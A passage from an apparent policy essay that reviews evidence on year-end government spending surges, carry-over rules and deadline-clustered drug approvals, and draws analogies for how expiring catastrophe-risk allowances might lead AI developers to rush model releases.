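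The clearest evidence that the deadline itself causes the rush comes from time zones. When the fiscal year ends at midnight in Washington, it is 9 p.m. in California. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that every September 30 someone on the East Coast called to ask whether he could use some money in his remaining three hours. In the contract data, last-day spending on contracts under $100,000 was 75 percent higher in the Pacific time zone, after adjusting for the zone's usual share. Larger contracts, which need more oversight, showed no such effect, and neither did small contracts earlier in the week. This fits the prediction that AI developers would use up an expiring allowance mainly on small changes.

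Congress adds to the surge by passing budgets late, but this explains only a small part of it. Congress never finished the budget on time between 2000 and 2009. According to Liebman and Mahoney's online appendix, in eight of those ten years nearly all the civilian agencies got their budgets from a single combined act passed well into the fiscal year. A delay of ten weeks, about the average, raised the last week's share of the year's spending by about 1 percentage point, from a base of 9 percent.

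### Information technology projects that began in the last week

A surge does no harm if the purchases are good. To measure quality, Liebman and Mahoney used the IT Dashboard, a public website where the government rates its major information technology projects. They analysed 686 projects with planned spending of $130 billion, and counted a project as year-end if the agency signed the first contract in the last week of September.

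The Dashboard rates each project from 0 to 10, using three scores. The cost score falls as actual costs move away from the plan in either direction. The schedule score is 10 for a project that is on average no more than 30 days late, 5 for one up to 90 days late and 0 for anything worse. The third score is a judgment by the agency's chief information officer (CIO) of the risk that the project will not achieve its goals. The overall rating is the average of the three scores or the CIO's score, whichever is lower. For example, a project that is on time and on budget scores 10 on both measures, but if the CIO gives it 2.5, its overall rating is 2.5 instead of the average of 7.5.

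Projects from the last week were rated much lower. Of the money in those projects, 48.7 percent went to ones rated in the bottom two of five bands, compared with 8.6 percent for the rest of the year. Liebman and Mahoney found that the odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high for last-week projects, depending on whether they controlled for the year, the agency or the type of project. In a simpler analysis, the average rating was one point lower for last-week projects.

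A few very large, poorly rated projects account for much of the gap. When every project counts equally, 10.6 percent of last-week projects were in the bottom two bands, compared with 5.7 percent of the others, and the odds of a lower rating were about 1.8 times as high. Among projects under $62 million, the difference was about the same size but could be due to chance. Most year-end projects turn out reasonably well, which might reassure an agency but not a regulator of catastrophic risk, because a risk budget is meant to guard against even a few very bad outcomes.

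### Could something else explain the low ratings?

Liebman and Mahoney considered several other reasons why year-end projects might get low ratings. One is that the least competent contracting offices are also the slowest, so their work piles up in September. If so, the rush itself would not be making the work worse. To test this, they compared projects from the same office at different times of year. They could identify the office for only 41 percent of projects, but within those offices ratings fell about as much as in the full sample.

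Year-end purchases might also be worse because agencies work through a fixed list of projects, starting with the best. The last projects would then not be waste, because the agency had always intended to pay for them. But with a fixed list, the right to carry money over would not change when agencies spend it, and the Department of Justice, which has that right for IT money, has hardly any year-end surge in IT spending. Last-week spending also varies more from year to year than spending in other weeks, with a standard deviation about 50 percent higher. That makes sense if agencies are using up whatever money is left after an unpredictable year, but a fixed list gives no particular reason for it.

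A third possibility is that CIOs mark projects down because they remember which ones began in the September rush. But CIOs who had been at their agency for three years or less, and so were less likely to have been there when a project started, marked these projects down about as much as longer-serving CIOs did.

The sample included only projects that were still running in March 2010. This probably makes the gap look smaller than it was, because agencies would already have cancelled some of the worst late projects and finished some of the best early ones.

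These checks make it fairly likely that the late projects really were worse, at least in the judgment of the CIOs responsible for them. But the whole effect comes from the CIOs' scores. Last-week projects did not have significantly worse cost or schedule scores. Liebman and Mahoney don't find this surprising, since agencies can reset a target after missing it, and CIOs are supposed to allow for that in their scores. The best-known evidence on the quality of year-end spending is therefore expert opinion, and the CIOs' scores don't show what went wrong.

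The rating also measures whether a project is likely to achieve its goals, which even a pointless project could do. It is therefore better evidence about careless work than about low-value purchases. Evidence about careless work is more useful for AI, because the main danger of a December release is unfinished testing.

Other features of the contracts suggest haste. In the last week, the share of spending on contracts that were open to competition but drew only one bid rose by 1.7 percentage points, from 20 percent. Officers relied less on contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs, which often need extra layers of approval, and slightly more on contracts that pay by the hour, which suit an officer without time to specify the work in detail. The extra approvals seem to have kept some risky contracts out of the rush, though officers partly replaced them with hourly ones.

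### The US record from 1980 to 2026

In 1980, a Senate subcommittee estimated that the federal government wasted 2 percent of its contract spending by rushing at the end of the year, according to *Putting it off for later*, economist Stuart Baumann's summary of his research on year-end spending. In 1980 and 1985, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that agencies spent somewhat more in the last quarter of the year than in the others.

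The GAO revisited the subject in 1998 and concluded that, after reforms to planning and competition, year-end spending was unlikely to cause problems on the same scale as before. It had no quarterly figures for 1997 because too few agencies had complied with the requirement to report them. Liebman and Mahoney call the GAO's conclusion wrong because their data, which begin six years later, show a large surge. The chair of a later Senate hearing, published as *Senate Hearing 114-127*, opened it on the last day of a fiscal year by citing a witness's finding that September spending would be nearly double August's.

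However, agencies do not spend everything. The Heritage Foundation (2021) cites a government count of $127.61 billion in Pentagon funds that were cancelled over about a decade, with the largest amount in operations and maintenance accounts, where the pressure to use money before it expires is strongest. Some of this may be money that the Pentagon committed in time but turned out not to need, because expired accounts stay open for five years for adjustments. Either way, the theoretical model's assumption that an agency always uses its whole budget is a simplification. AI developers would probably also leave some of their risk allowance unused, even with a strong incentive to use it.

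The most recent surge was at the Pentagon in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026. A law passed in summer 2025 had given it $156 billion to use over several years. Roll Call's *DOD spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026) reports that senators complained in late July that more than $75 billion was still unspent. By the end of September the Pentagon had committed about 90 percent of the total, which implies that it committed roughly $60 billion in ten weeks, at nearly four times its monthly rate over the preceding year. It was also spending a regular budget of about $860 billion, and in the last week it rushed to commit the remaining $93 million of a $400 million fund for arming Ukraine.

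Under a 1985 deficit law, any of the $156 billion still uncommitted on October 1 faced a cut of 8.3 percent, but the rest would remain available. If the Pentagon had stopped in July with $75 billion left, it would have lost about $6.2 billion. With about $15.6 billion left at the end of September, it stood to lose about $1.3 billion. If this cut caused the surge, an agency will rush to avoid even a small loss, and a risk budget that let developers keep most of their unused allowance might still produce a surge. But the senators' complaints could also have hurried the Pentagon, and one episode isn't enough to separate the two causes. It is also too early to know how good the purchases were.

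### Other countries

German has a word for the habit, *Dezemberfieber* or "December fever", and Siemroth (2022), in *Reducing "Dezemberfieber"*, reviews the research on it for German readers. In Canada, where the fiscal year ends on March 31, the minister in charge of the Treasury Board has called it "March Madness". Published figures for single countries vary widely:

- In Austria, Christl and Köppl-Turyna (2017), in *December fever rages*, found that the government paid out around 17 percent more in December than in an average month.
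- In Egypt, spending in the last month of the fiscal year is more than twice the average for the other months, according to the EBRD's *Do governments go Christmas shopping?*, from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development.
- In Australia, government agencies approved more than three times as much spending in May and June as in other months, according to The Canberra Times' *Everyone except the government knows about the public service's end-of-budget-year splurge*, which admits that its test was imperfect.

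Much of the difference between the Austrian and Australian results may come from what they count. The Austrian figure covers total payments, including those whose timing can't easily change, while the Australian test left out complex, long-term purchases.

None of these figures can separate the effect of the fiscal year-end from that of the season, because in most countries the fiscal year ends in December, when people might spend more anyway. Eichenauer (2016), in *December fever in public finance*, avoided this problem by studying 27 rich countries' payments into World Bank aid funds from 2002 to 2013. Six of them, including the United States, Japan and Britain, end their fiscal year in March, June or September. The surge followed each country's own fiscal calendar. On average, a country paid $86.5 million in its last fiscal quarter, compared with about $52 million in each of the other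 three. Her regressions give higher multiples, probably because they use logarithms, which give a lot of weight to periods when a country paid little or nothing.

Baumann and Klymak (2022), in *Do governments crowd out governments?*, studied 399 British embassies and other overseas offices, which all follow the British fiscal year but operate in countries whose fiscal years vary. Between 2008 and 2018, the offices in every country spent more in March, the last month of the British year, than in an average month. For everyday running costs, the March surge was about a quarter larger in countries whose own governments also finish their year in March. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no such difference. Even so, a shared deadline seems to add to the rush, and under a calendar-year risk budget all AI developers would share one.

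Two studies outside the United States measured what year-end spending bought. One looked at Germany in the 1980s and early 1990s, where employment offices sometimes filled training courses because they had money to use up. Fitzenberger, Furdas and Sajons (2016), in *End-of-Year Spending and the Long-Run Employment Effects*, found that unemployed people who got a place only for budget reasons did not benefit, although the courses had modest long-run benefits for participants on average. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the value of the last purchase in a budget, and that value was roughly zero, as the theory would predict.

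Ukrainian public bodies paid more for what they bought at the end of the year. Klymak and Baumann (2022), in *Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year*, studied 10.79 million lots that these bodies put out to suppliers from 2017 to 2021. December had 79 percent more lots than an average month but only 34 percent more spending, because the extra purchases were small. Public bodies had to hold an online auction for anything they expected to cost more than 50,000 hryvnia (about $1,760), and the share of lots above that threshold in December was less than half the share in other months. The late-night spending on the US West Coast was similar, in that the rush was also confined to contracts that avoided closer oversight.

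The average December lot attracted 1.4 bidders, compared with 2.2 in January. Prices, measured against the expected price each buyer publishes in advance, were at least 1 percent higher in December than in an average month. Klymak and Baumann also used a neural network to work out suppliers' costs from their bids, and estimated that margins on lots with little competition were about 7.5 percent higher at the end of the year. The 1 percent price difference is small compared with the gap in the US ratings, but the two results don't conflict, because prices don't measure whether anyone needed the goods.

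### Late purchases that did no visible harm

Some year-end spending only brings forward purchases an agency would have made anyway. Balakrishnan, Soderstrom and West studied spending at 31 US Army hospitals from 1998 to 2002 in *Spending Patterns with Lapsing Budgets*. According to Newswise's *Study of Army Hospitals Shows Increased but Not Unwise End-of-Year Spending*, monthly spending was lowest when the fiscal year began, at an average of $5.3 million in October and $5.6 million in November. It then stayed between $6.1 million and $6.9 million until September, when it jumped to $7.7 million. Most of the late money went on medicines and medical equipment, which the hospitals used up during the autumn. The researchers concluded that the managers were not wasteful, though Balakrishnan said the study could not show whether the uneven spending harmed the hospitals' finances.

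Finnish local governments seem to do the same. *Year-end purchases in Finnish municipalities* (2018) matched budgets with purchase records and found that December spending was higher where more of the budget was unused at the start of the month. Lower spending in January and February followed, which suggests that at least some of the December surge was early buying for the new year.

The aid payments that Eichenauer studied may not have been wasteful either. The World Bank's funds can hold money for years until a good project comes along, so a government that pays into one in December can meet its deadline without rushing to choose a project. Governments seem to use the funds this way. In its last fiscal quarter, a country made first payments to about 0.8 more funds than usual, compared with an average of 1.3 across all quarters.

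Medicines can be stored, and money can sit in a World Bank fund, so these buyers could meet the deadline without making a worse choice. An AI developer could do the same only if it had a finished model that it had planned to release in January. Releasing that model in December instead would add little risk. The hospitals are a poor guide to a model that still needs six weeks of testing, because releasing it early would mean skipping the testing.

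### Procrastination and poor planning

*Putting It Off for Later* (Baumann 2019) attributes the surge to procrastination rather than to agencies holding money back in case they need it. In this account, officials put off spending because spending well takes effort, then rush at the end of the year, when their managers judge them partly on whether they have used their budgets. Baumann reports that in the final month of the fiscal year, spending on buildings, equipment and other capital goods was 1.91 times the monthly average for the UK government and 3.06 times the average for Northern Ireland's.

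*Putting it off for later* gives three pieces of evidence against the idea that departments hold money back as a reserve and spend it at year-end. First, Britain began letting departments keep unspent money from the 1998–99 fiscal year, and the surge did not shrink noticeably. Second, among Northern Ireland's departments from 2008 to 2013, those with the least uncertain spending had the largest surges, the opposite of what we would expect if departments needed reserves. Third, departments' needs would have to be implausibly hard to predict for reserves to explain a surge as large as the real one. Eichenauer summarises this last point by saying that Liebman and Mahoney's model assumes more than ten times as much uncertainty as professional forecasters face with figures such as unemployment.

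Liebman and Mahoney compared projects from the same office, which makes it less likely that the late projects were worse because slow offices also do worse work. Their comparison doesn't rule out Baumann's claim that officials in general put things off. If they do, every office would do worse work in September than in March, which is the pattern Liebman and Mahoney found.

Eichenauer's explanation is bad planning. In her 2016 study, countries with more effective bureaucracies had much smaller surges, and she found no conclusive support for either of the other theories. A later version, *December Fever in Public Finance* (Eichenauer 2020), found more support for the idea of a reserve. Countries spent less at the end of the year when they had faced unexpected demands, as they would if they had been holding money back for emergencies. Balakrishnan and colleagues also found evidence of a reserve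 in the Army hospitals. Spending fell by more at the start of the year than it had risen at the end of the previous one, so managers were building up a reserve as well as using up their stocks. In Estonia, only discretionary spending such as investment and defence rises in December, and the EBRD suggests that the government waits until it is more certain of its revenue.

Each explanation probably accounts for part of the surge, but some apply less to AI than others. A company racing its rivals has little reason to procrastinate on a release, so if procrastination causes much of the surge in government, developers with expiring allowances would surge less than agencies do. Baumann's objection about uncertainty is weaker for developers, though, because a new model's capabilities are usually harder to predict than a department's needs.

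## What happens when unused allowance can be carried over

If agencies rush to spend because their money is about to expire, they should stop rushing when they can carry it over. There would be no reason to expect this change if the cause were procrastination or poor planning, the main rival explanations. The US Department of Justice can carry over some of its money but not the rest, so comparing how it spends the two can test whether expiry causes the rush.

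### Computer money at the Department of Justice

In 1992, the Justice Department obtained special authority to move unspent money, up to 4 percent of its annual revenue, into a fund that it can use for up to five years on information technology (IT) and related projects. It moved $1.8 billion this way between 1994 and 2006. Its other contract money still expires on September 30. Liebman and Mahoney compared the share of each kind of spending that fell in the last week of the fiscal year, at Justice and elsewhere.

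| | Last week's share of IT spending | Last week's share of other contract spending |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

Liebman and Mahoney used difference-in-differences to account for the possibilities that Justice might simply be a well-organised department and that IT might have its own calendar. At other agencies, the last week's share of spending was 3.6 percentage points higher for IT than for everything else. If Justice had followed the same pattern, its IT share would have been 3.6 points above its non-IT share of 9.3 percent, or 12.9 percent. The real figure was 9.5 points lower. The estimate draws on 1,566 IT contracts at Justice, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. Most of the surge is gone, though some may remain, since perfectly even spending would put 1.9 percent in each week.

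The Justice Department got its carry-over authority in 1992, but the contract data start in 2004, so they don't show its IT spending before the change. A larger sample of contracts would not fix this. The estimate assumes that, without carry-over, Justice's IT spending would have surged at year-end as IT spending does at other agencies. If the department happens to buy the sort of IT that suppliers bill for evenly through the year, the estimate overstates the effect of carry-over. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that procrastination causes the rush, because Justice's other purchases surge about as much as those of other agencies, and its officials would have to be prompt only when buying IT.

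There is much less evidence on quality. At other agencies, IT projects that began in the last week of the year were rated 4.7 out of 10 on average, against 6.6 for the rest of the year. At Justice, the rating was higher for the last week, at 8.3 against 6.7. But Justice had only 15 projects in the data, and only one of them, its highest-rated, began in the last week.

Liebman and Mahoney urge caution about a result that comes from one observation, though they add that it is statistically significant at the 1 percent level. The evidence is probably weaker than that suggests, because one late project can't show how much late projects at Justice vary, and the calculation in effect leaves that variation out. Even if timing had no effect on quality at Justice, its one late project would have had a 1 in 15 chance of ranking highest. So there is good evidence that carry-over removed most of a surge,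 but only weak evidence that it prevented bad purchases.

### What a carbon permit was worth when nobody could keep it

Companies traded permits every day in the European carbon market, so prices there show how expiry affects a permit's value. In 2007, the price of a first-phase permit, which could not be used after December, fell to under 20 cents. At the same time, companies were paying around 20 euros, more than a hundred times as much, for permits for the second phase, which would run from 2008 to 2012. Either permit covered one tonne of carbon dioxide, often from the same power station.

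Expiry doesn't explain that whole difference, because governments had also issued too many first-phase permits and set a tighter limit for the second phase. But the surplus was only a few percent of the first-phase total. If companies could have kept those permits, they would have added little to five years of second-phase supply, and nobody would have accepted 20 cents for a permit that would be worth nearly 20 euros in January. By this rough estimate, the surplus alone would have lowered the price slightly. The price fell to almost nothing only because companies couldn't keep their permits, as Alberola and Chevallier's account of the collapse also suggests.

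Expiry would have had the opposite effect if permits had been scarce. A company that ended the first phase with too few permits had to pay a fine of 40 euros a tonne and still make up the shortfall afterwards, so companies would have bid the price above 40 euros in the last weeks. An expiring permit is therefore worth either a great deal or nothing on its last day, depending on whether there are enough permits to cover emissions.

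In the second phase, unlike the first, unused permits did not expire at the end of the phase. After the recession of 2008 and 2009, companies built up nearly two billion spare permits, about a year's worth of emissions and far more than the first-phase surplus. The price fell to around 5 euros but stayed above zero because companies could keep the permits for use after 2012.

If annual risk allowances could be neither carried over nor traded, extra allowance in late December would be worth nothing to a developer with some to spare, but a great deal to one that had run out and had a valuable model ready to release.

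### How much carry-over is worth

Liebman and Mahoney estimated what the government as a whole would gain from carry-over by using the twelve-month version of their model, which they had already calibrated to real federal contracts. They ran it over an infinite series of years, then changed the rules and observed how the simulated agency responded.

With full carry-over, Congress could cut the agency's budget by 13 percent and get the same value from the agency's spending. The agency would no longer have to make its worst September purchases. It would also start most years with some savings, so it could spend more freely if urgent needs arose in October. An agency that could both save and borrow from future budgets would gain about 19 percent, although Liebman and Mahoney call that an upper bound because real agencies can already ask Congress for extra money in an emergency.

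Much weaker rules would get most of the benefit.

| Rule | Share of the gain from full carry-over |
|---|---|
| One extra month to use old money | 41% |
| Two extra months | 66% |
| Four extra months | 90% |
| Budgets that last two years | 70% |
| Budgets that last three years | 90% |

In a 2013 version of the paper, Liebman and Mahoney estimated that a three-month grace period would achieve almost three-quarters of the full gain.

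A two-month grace period helps reduce the year-end rush, rather than just moving it from September to November, because by November the agency has its new budget. Take an agency that gets $100 million a year, or about $8.3 million a month, and has $12 million left on September 30. With no grace period, it has to find $12 million of things to buy at once. With two extra months, it can pay for October's ordinary purchases and nearly half of November's with the old money, leaving the new budget available in case of an emergency. It would need to waste money only if it had more left over than it could sensibly use in two months, which seldom happens.

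This works because an agency always has ordinary purchases to make. But a developer with one major release a quarter might have nothing ready during a one-month grace period, and would then face the same choice a month later. A two-month grace period would be long enough for the developer in the introduction, whose model needed six more weeks of testing.

The percentages depend on the model's assumption that agencies neither procrastinate nor hold money in flexible contracts. Agencies that do either would gain less from carry-over. Liebman and Mahoney also mention a more practical obstacle. Unless the office that saves money can keep it, each office will go on spending everything it has. An AI company could have the same problem if a product team held back a risky feature in November and another team used the saved allowance in January.

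### When the budget-setter takes the savings back

All of these gains depend on Congress ignoring what the agency has saved. Suppose Congress thinks an agency should have $100 million to spend next year, and the agency carries over $10 million. The obvious response is to grant it $90 million. The agency then has the same $100 million it would have had anyway, and has given up whatever the $10 million would have bought in September. An agency that expects this will spend the money. Liebman and Mahoney prove that if Congress cannot commit in advance to ignoring savings, the agency never carries anything over, so the right to do so makes no difference.

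If Congress funds an agency up to the level it considers right and counts the money carried over, it will appropriate less new money. Unlike the ratchet effect, this can happen even if Congress does not conclude that the agency needs less.

The best policy in the model is to promise the agency the same budget every year, however much it has saved. Letting it keep half of its savings would leave some of the waste in place, because a saved dollar would be worth only about 50 cents to the agency, so it would still spend that dollar on something worth 60 cents. The Pentagon's leftover money in September 2026 faced a cut of only 8.3 percent, so by the same reasoning, a purchase made to avoid the cut was worth making only if it was at least about 92 percent as good as what the money could buy later. If the Pentagon behaved like the agency in the model, its surge that month was large but not very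 wasteful.

Carryover can reduce waste even if Congress might take the savings. In the simulations, a 25 percent chance that Congress will leave them alone achieves more than half of the full gain. That chance makes a saved dollar worth roughly 25 cents to an agency, which is enough to stop it from spending the dollar on something worth 10 cents, and the very worst purchases account for much of the loss. If Congress does take the money, it goes back to the public.

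Liebman and Mahoney suggest making the promise more believable by leaving saved amounts out of the standard budget tables, so that they are harder to find. A short grace period would also help, because Congress usually passes its budgets late and the old money would often be gone before it decided on the new amount. The Justice Department has already faced the problem. In 2008, Senator Tom Coburn complained in a report that the department kept "unneeded and unspent money" from one year to the next instead of returning it "to the taxpayers".

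An AI regulator could hardly use the first of these methods, because it would have to track how much unused allowance for catastrophe risk each developer had saved, and it would face pressure to act if the amount was large.

### Britain's £20 billion of unspent budgets

The British government tried carry-over on a much larger scale. *Conceding flexibility in fiscal management* describes how the Treasury imposed firm annual cash limits to regain control of spending after the crises of the 1970s. Departments complained, and in July 1983 the Treasury gave way and introduced a scheme called End-Year Flexibility. A later version let departments accumulate unspent budget from year to year, with no expiry date.

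By the start of the 2009–10 fiscal year, the stock of unused allowance had reached about £20.5 billion. A year later it was £18.9 billion, nearly 5 percent of departments' annual spending, according to HM Treasury's *Public Expenditure 2009-10 Provisional Outturn* (2010). The Department of Health held £5.5 billion of it. The Department of Energy and Climate Change held £1.2 billion, about 40 percent of its spending that year, while the Department for Work and Pensions held only £6 million. During 2009–10, new underspending added £6.3 billion to the stock, more than the £3.2 billion removed by withdrawals and other changes. The total fell only because of a further £4.7 billion of adjustments and reallocations.

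Departments could not use their savings without the Treasury's approval, so it would be unfair to call all of this hoarding. There was also no money set aside, and the same White Paper calls the stocks "a purely notional concept". HM Treasury's *Action to tackle unfunded spending commitments*, a press release from July 2010, explains that the Treasury paid each year's claims out of whatever other departments failed to spend that year. If the claims were larger than that, it had to use its emergency reserve and then borrow. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *How effectively does government control its spending?* also explains that the Treasury credited departments with their underspending and, in effect, spent it too. This could continue as long as most departments didn't ask for their money at the same time.

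The coalition government that took office in 2010 inherited plans that relied on such claims. In July it got four departments to give up £1.5 billion of spending that depended on them or on the reserve, including £1 billion at the Department for Education. In October it announced that the scheme would end. *Spending Review 2010* (2010) acknowledges that the scheme was meant to discourage wasteful year-end spending, but says that departments had accumulated around £20 billion that "would further increase the deficit if they were spent". The government abolished the scheme at the end of the fiscal year and cancelled all the accumulated savings. Its last request to Parliament under the old rules, in HM Treasury's *Spring Supplementary Estimates 2010-11*, included £2.1 billion of saved budgets, about a ninth of what departments had accumulated.

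Departments lost savings they had built up over years, and would have lost nothing if they had spent everything. Liebman and Mahoney warn of this risk in their theory, and it may help explain why the British year-end surge did not shrink noticeably after carry-over began, a finding of Baumann's that otherwise counts against the theory. If departments doubted that they would ever be able to use their savings, they still had a reason to spend in March. Procrastination would also explain the finding, and the British figures aren't enough to show which explanation is right. The Canadian evidence is similarly ambiguous. Canada lets agencies carry over up to 5 percent of their budgets, but in 2012 the responsible minister was still calling for an end to "March Madness".

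The replacement, called Budget Exchange, limits how much departments can carry over and for how long. Under HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* (2025), which covers 2025–26, a department with a total budget below £2 billion may carry over at most 2 percent of its budget for day-to-day spending. The limit is 1 percent for departments with budgets between £2 billion and £14 billion and 0.75 percent for those above £14 billion. All three limits double for capital spending. Programmes with a capital budget of more than £50 million a year can apply to carry over up to 20 percent of it.

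A department also can't carry the same money forward twice, so its savings never build up beyond one year's limit. In the Treasury's example, a department with £1 billion a year expects to underspend by £20 million in the first year, so it gets £1,020 million in the second. In the second year it expects to underspend by £30 million, but it may carry over only £10 million because the rules subtract the £20 million it brought forward. In the third year it expects to underspend by £10 million, the same amount it brought forward, so it can't carry over any of it.

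A British department has to declare its underspending before the fiscal year ends on March 31, probably by late November or early December. Money it finds to be spare in February lapses, as it would with no carry-over. Britain has therefore got rid of the stock of carried-over allowance by bringing back expiry for the last few months of the year, when the temptation to spend is strongest.

### A stock of saved risk

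The British stock did no harm while it was unspent. At worst, departments could have added about £20 billion to the deficit by spending it on thousands of ordinary purchases, any of which the Treasury could refuse. A stock of saved catastrophe allowance is more dangerous because a developer could use all of it on one release.

Under a monthly budget of 1 percent with unlimited carry-over, a developer that uses 0.25 percent in each of the first twelve months saves 9 percent. Such low early use is plausible because Lifland and colleagues expect the early months to be less dangerous than the later ones. In the thirteenth month, the developer could release a model with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without breaking the rules. If three developers did this, the combined risk would be about 27 percent, assuming their risks were independent. If unused allowance expired each month,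 each developer could use at most 1 percent in that month.

If unused allowance had expired, most of the early allowance would have lapsed because the developer had no use for it, and the risk over the thirteen months would have totaled at most 4 percent. A defender of carry-over could reply that the developer used no more than the 13 percent the rules allowed over that period, and that the public had a year of lower risk first. That delay is a real benefit, but carry-over still turns a limit that was too loose in the early months into extra risk in the later ones. It also makes errors in the risk estimates more dangerous. If assessors estimate a release's risk at half its true level, they miss 1 percentage point of risk on a release rated at 1 percent and 10 points on one rated at 10 percent.

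A regulator alarmed by the size of the stock could cancel it, as the British government did. British departments couldn't rush to use their savings first, because they needed the Treasury's approval. Developers that didn't need approval would have a strong reason to rush as soon as they suspected that the rules might change, and they would have several years' allowance to use rather than the remainder of one year's. Requiring approval for each use would prevent that rush, but it would also make developers less sure that they could ever use what they saved, which would give them a reason to use each year's allowance before December 31 instead of saving it.

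## Drug approvals before deadlines and the harm that followed

When an agency rushes its purchases in September, the main harm is wasted money. Approving a medicine is more like releasing an AI model, because both require deciding whether a product is safe enough for the public, and a wrong decision can injure people. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a drug after reviewing an application that can run to 100,000 pages. It also sets the dose, the permitted uses and the warnings on the label, so a hurried reviewer who gets one of these wrong can harm patients even if the drug deserves approval. AI assessors would have a similar job, because a model's risk depends partly on its safeguards and on who can use it.

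Neither drug regulators nor drug companies have an allowance that expires. If approvals still cluster before certain dates, and the drugs approved then turn out worse, something other than an expiring allowance can cause a rush, and the reviewers may be the ones rushing.

### A December surge without an expiring budget

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) collected the dates of 3,312 US drug approvals from January 1980 to September 2016, and of 4,871 approvals in the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea up to June 2014. December accounted for 15.07 percent of the US approvals, about twice the average for the other months, and 21.06 percent of the approvals elsewhere, nearly three times the average.

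Approvals also cluster at the end of each month, with 45.5 percent in the US and 50.5 percent in the other countries falling on or after the 21st. (The paper describes these figures as the excess over other periods, but its regression results only make sense if they are shares of the total.) Approvals also rise before some holidays. In the week before Thanksgiving, the FDA approved roughly 50 percent more drugs than in an ordinary week outside December, while other countries' regulators approved slightly fewer than usual. China, Japan and South Korea had a small, marginally significant surge before Lunar New Year, and Western countries had none.

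Cohen and colleagues know of no country that formally judges its drug regulators on how many drugs they approve by the end of the year. Regulators have targets for how long a review should take, but these differ between countries (300 days in the US, 210 in the EU and 360 in Japan) and run from the day each application arrives, so they would not make all regulators hurry in December. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, so if it were trying to reach an annual total, the surge would come in September, when that year ends.

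Cohen and colleagues prefer the "desk-clearing" explanation, that reviewers like to finish old work before a new period begins. They support it with the finding that regulators approve especially many drugs in December when they have approved relatively few earlier in the year.

If they are right, letting AI developers carry over unused allowance might not prevent a year-end surge, because the assessors could still treat December as the time to finish things. The Justice Department's IT spending hardly surges now that the money no longer expires, which suggests that carryover could work. But its officials were deciding when to buy things for their own department, whereas drug reviewers have a backlog of other people's applications, so the calendar may matter more to them.

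### Were the December drugs less safe?

To compare safety, Cohen and colleagues counted the reports of suspected side effects that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the US and EU authorities. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports in both places than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, although the US result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Drugs approved in the last third of a month had about 24 percent more reports in the US and 8 percent more in the EU.

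Popular drugs get more reports because more people take them. Cohen and colleagues could adjust for this in the US using prescription data. With that and several other adjustments, the December gap grew to about 41 percent, and reports of deaths were about 24 percent higher.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the reports are compared. Wonder (2020), in *FDA's deadline problem?*, quotes Cohen telling the *Wall Street Journal* that December drugs had "about twice as many adverse effects". The paper's appendix has a similar figure for the US, which comes from comparing the raw number of reports. The 20 percent figure comes from comparing logarithms, which give less weight to the drugs with the most reports. Much of the doubling therefore probably comes from a few drugs with very many reports, just as a few large projects accounted for much of the gap in the government's IT ratings.

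The December drugs were no more novel than other drugs, either in their chemistry or in their biological targets, which is evidence against regulators saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. Companies also don't seem to have timed their applications in the hope of a lenient December review. To get a December deadline in the US, a company would have to apply in February for a standard review or in June for a faster priority review. Cohen and colleagues worked out when each US drug in their later data was due and found no surge in December. The drugs due then had no more reports than the rest. Only drugs actually approved in December had more, which suggests that the reviewers' behaviour was responsible.

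Workload seems to matter too. When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, the drugs approved that month had about 10 percent more reports each. Cohen and colleagues can't tell whether reviewers had more applications in those years or felt more pressure to raise a low total, because they don't know when regulators rejected drugs.

One result in the study's appendix casts doubt on the evidence of extra harm. Drugs the FDA approved in the week before Lunar New Year did not have significantly more reports of adverse effects overall, but they had about two-thirds more reports of deaths, and of serious effects generally, and both differences were statistically significant. American reviewers have no obvious reason to hurry before that holiday, so these differences may well be due to chance. The study's tests probably overstate the significance of chance differences,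 because each US drug appears in the data about three times on average, once for each disease it treats, and the tests count those entries as different drugs. The surge in approvals is therefore much better established than the extra harm.

### The estimate of 1,400 to 9,000 deaths

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cost between 1,400 and 9,000 lives a year in the US and EU. They reach the lower figure as follows:

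1. Regulators approve 77 drugs each December.
2. A drug from another month has about 1,200 reports of side effects, so 20 percent more would be 240 extra reports per drug, or about 18,500 in total.
3. In the US, 7.6 percent of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths.

The higher figures come from other assumptions about the same quantities.

This calculation is very rough, and its authors call it "back-of-the-envelope". It counts every extra report of a death as a death caused by the rush, although a report records only a suspicion. On the other hand, many side effects go unreported. The figure of 77 drugs is also puzzling, because the study's own data show an average of about 44 approvals per December, even with the Asian countries included. The calculation also assumes that more careful reviewers would have approved the same drugs with better labels and doses, and that this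 would have brought the number of reports down to the normal level.

Even with an accurate count of deaths, we could not tell whether the December approvals did more harm than good, because if regulators are usually too cautious, a more lenient review could help more patients than it injures. Cohen and colleagues had no data on the benefits and leave the question open. They point out that a regulator that is too cautious should relax its standards for all drugs, rather than only for those whose reviews happen to end in December. Likewise, if an AI risk budget is too strict, the regulator should raise it, since careless December reviews would loosen it only for the developers whose models were under review at the time.

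### A deadline for each drug

The FDA also has formal deadlines, which a 1992 law introduced. Drug companies began paying fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and the agency had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. It had six months to review a priority drug and 12 months for a standard one. After 1997, the limit for standard drugs fell to 10 months. If the agency missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees. Once a review was late, it no longer counted towards the target, so the agency had less reason to hurry it.

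In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that approvals clustered just before these deadlines, and that the drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems once on the market. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis over a longer period.

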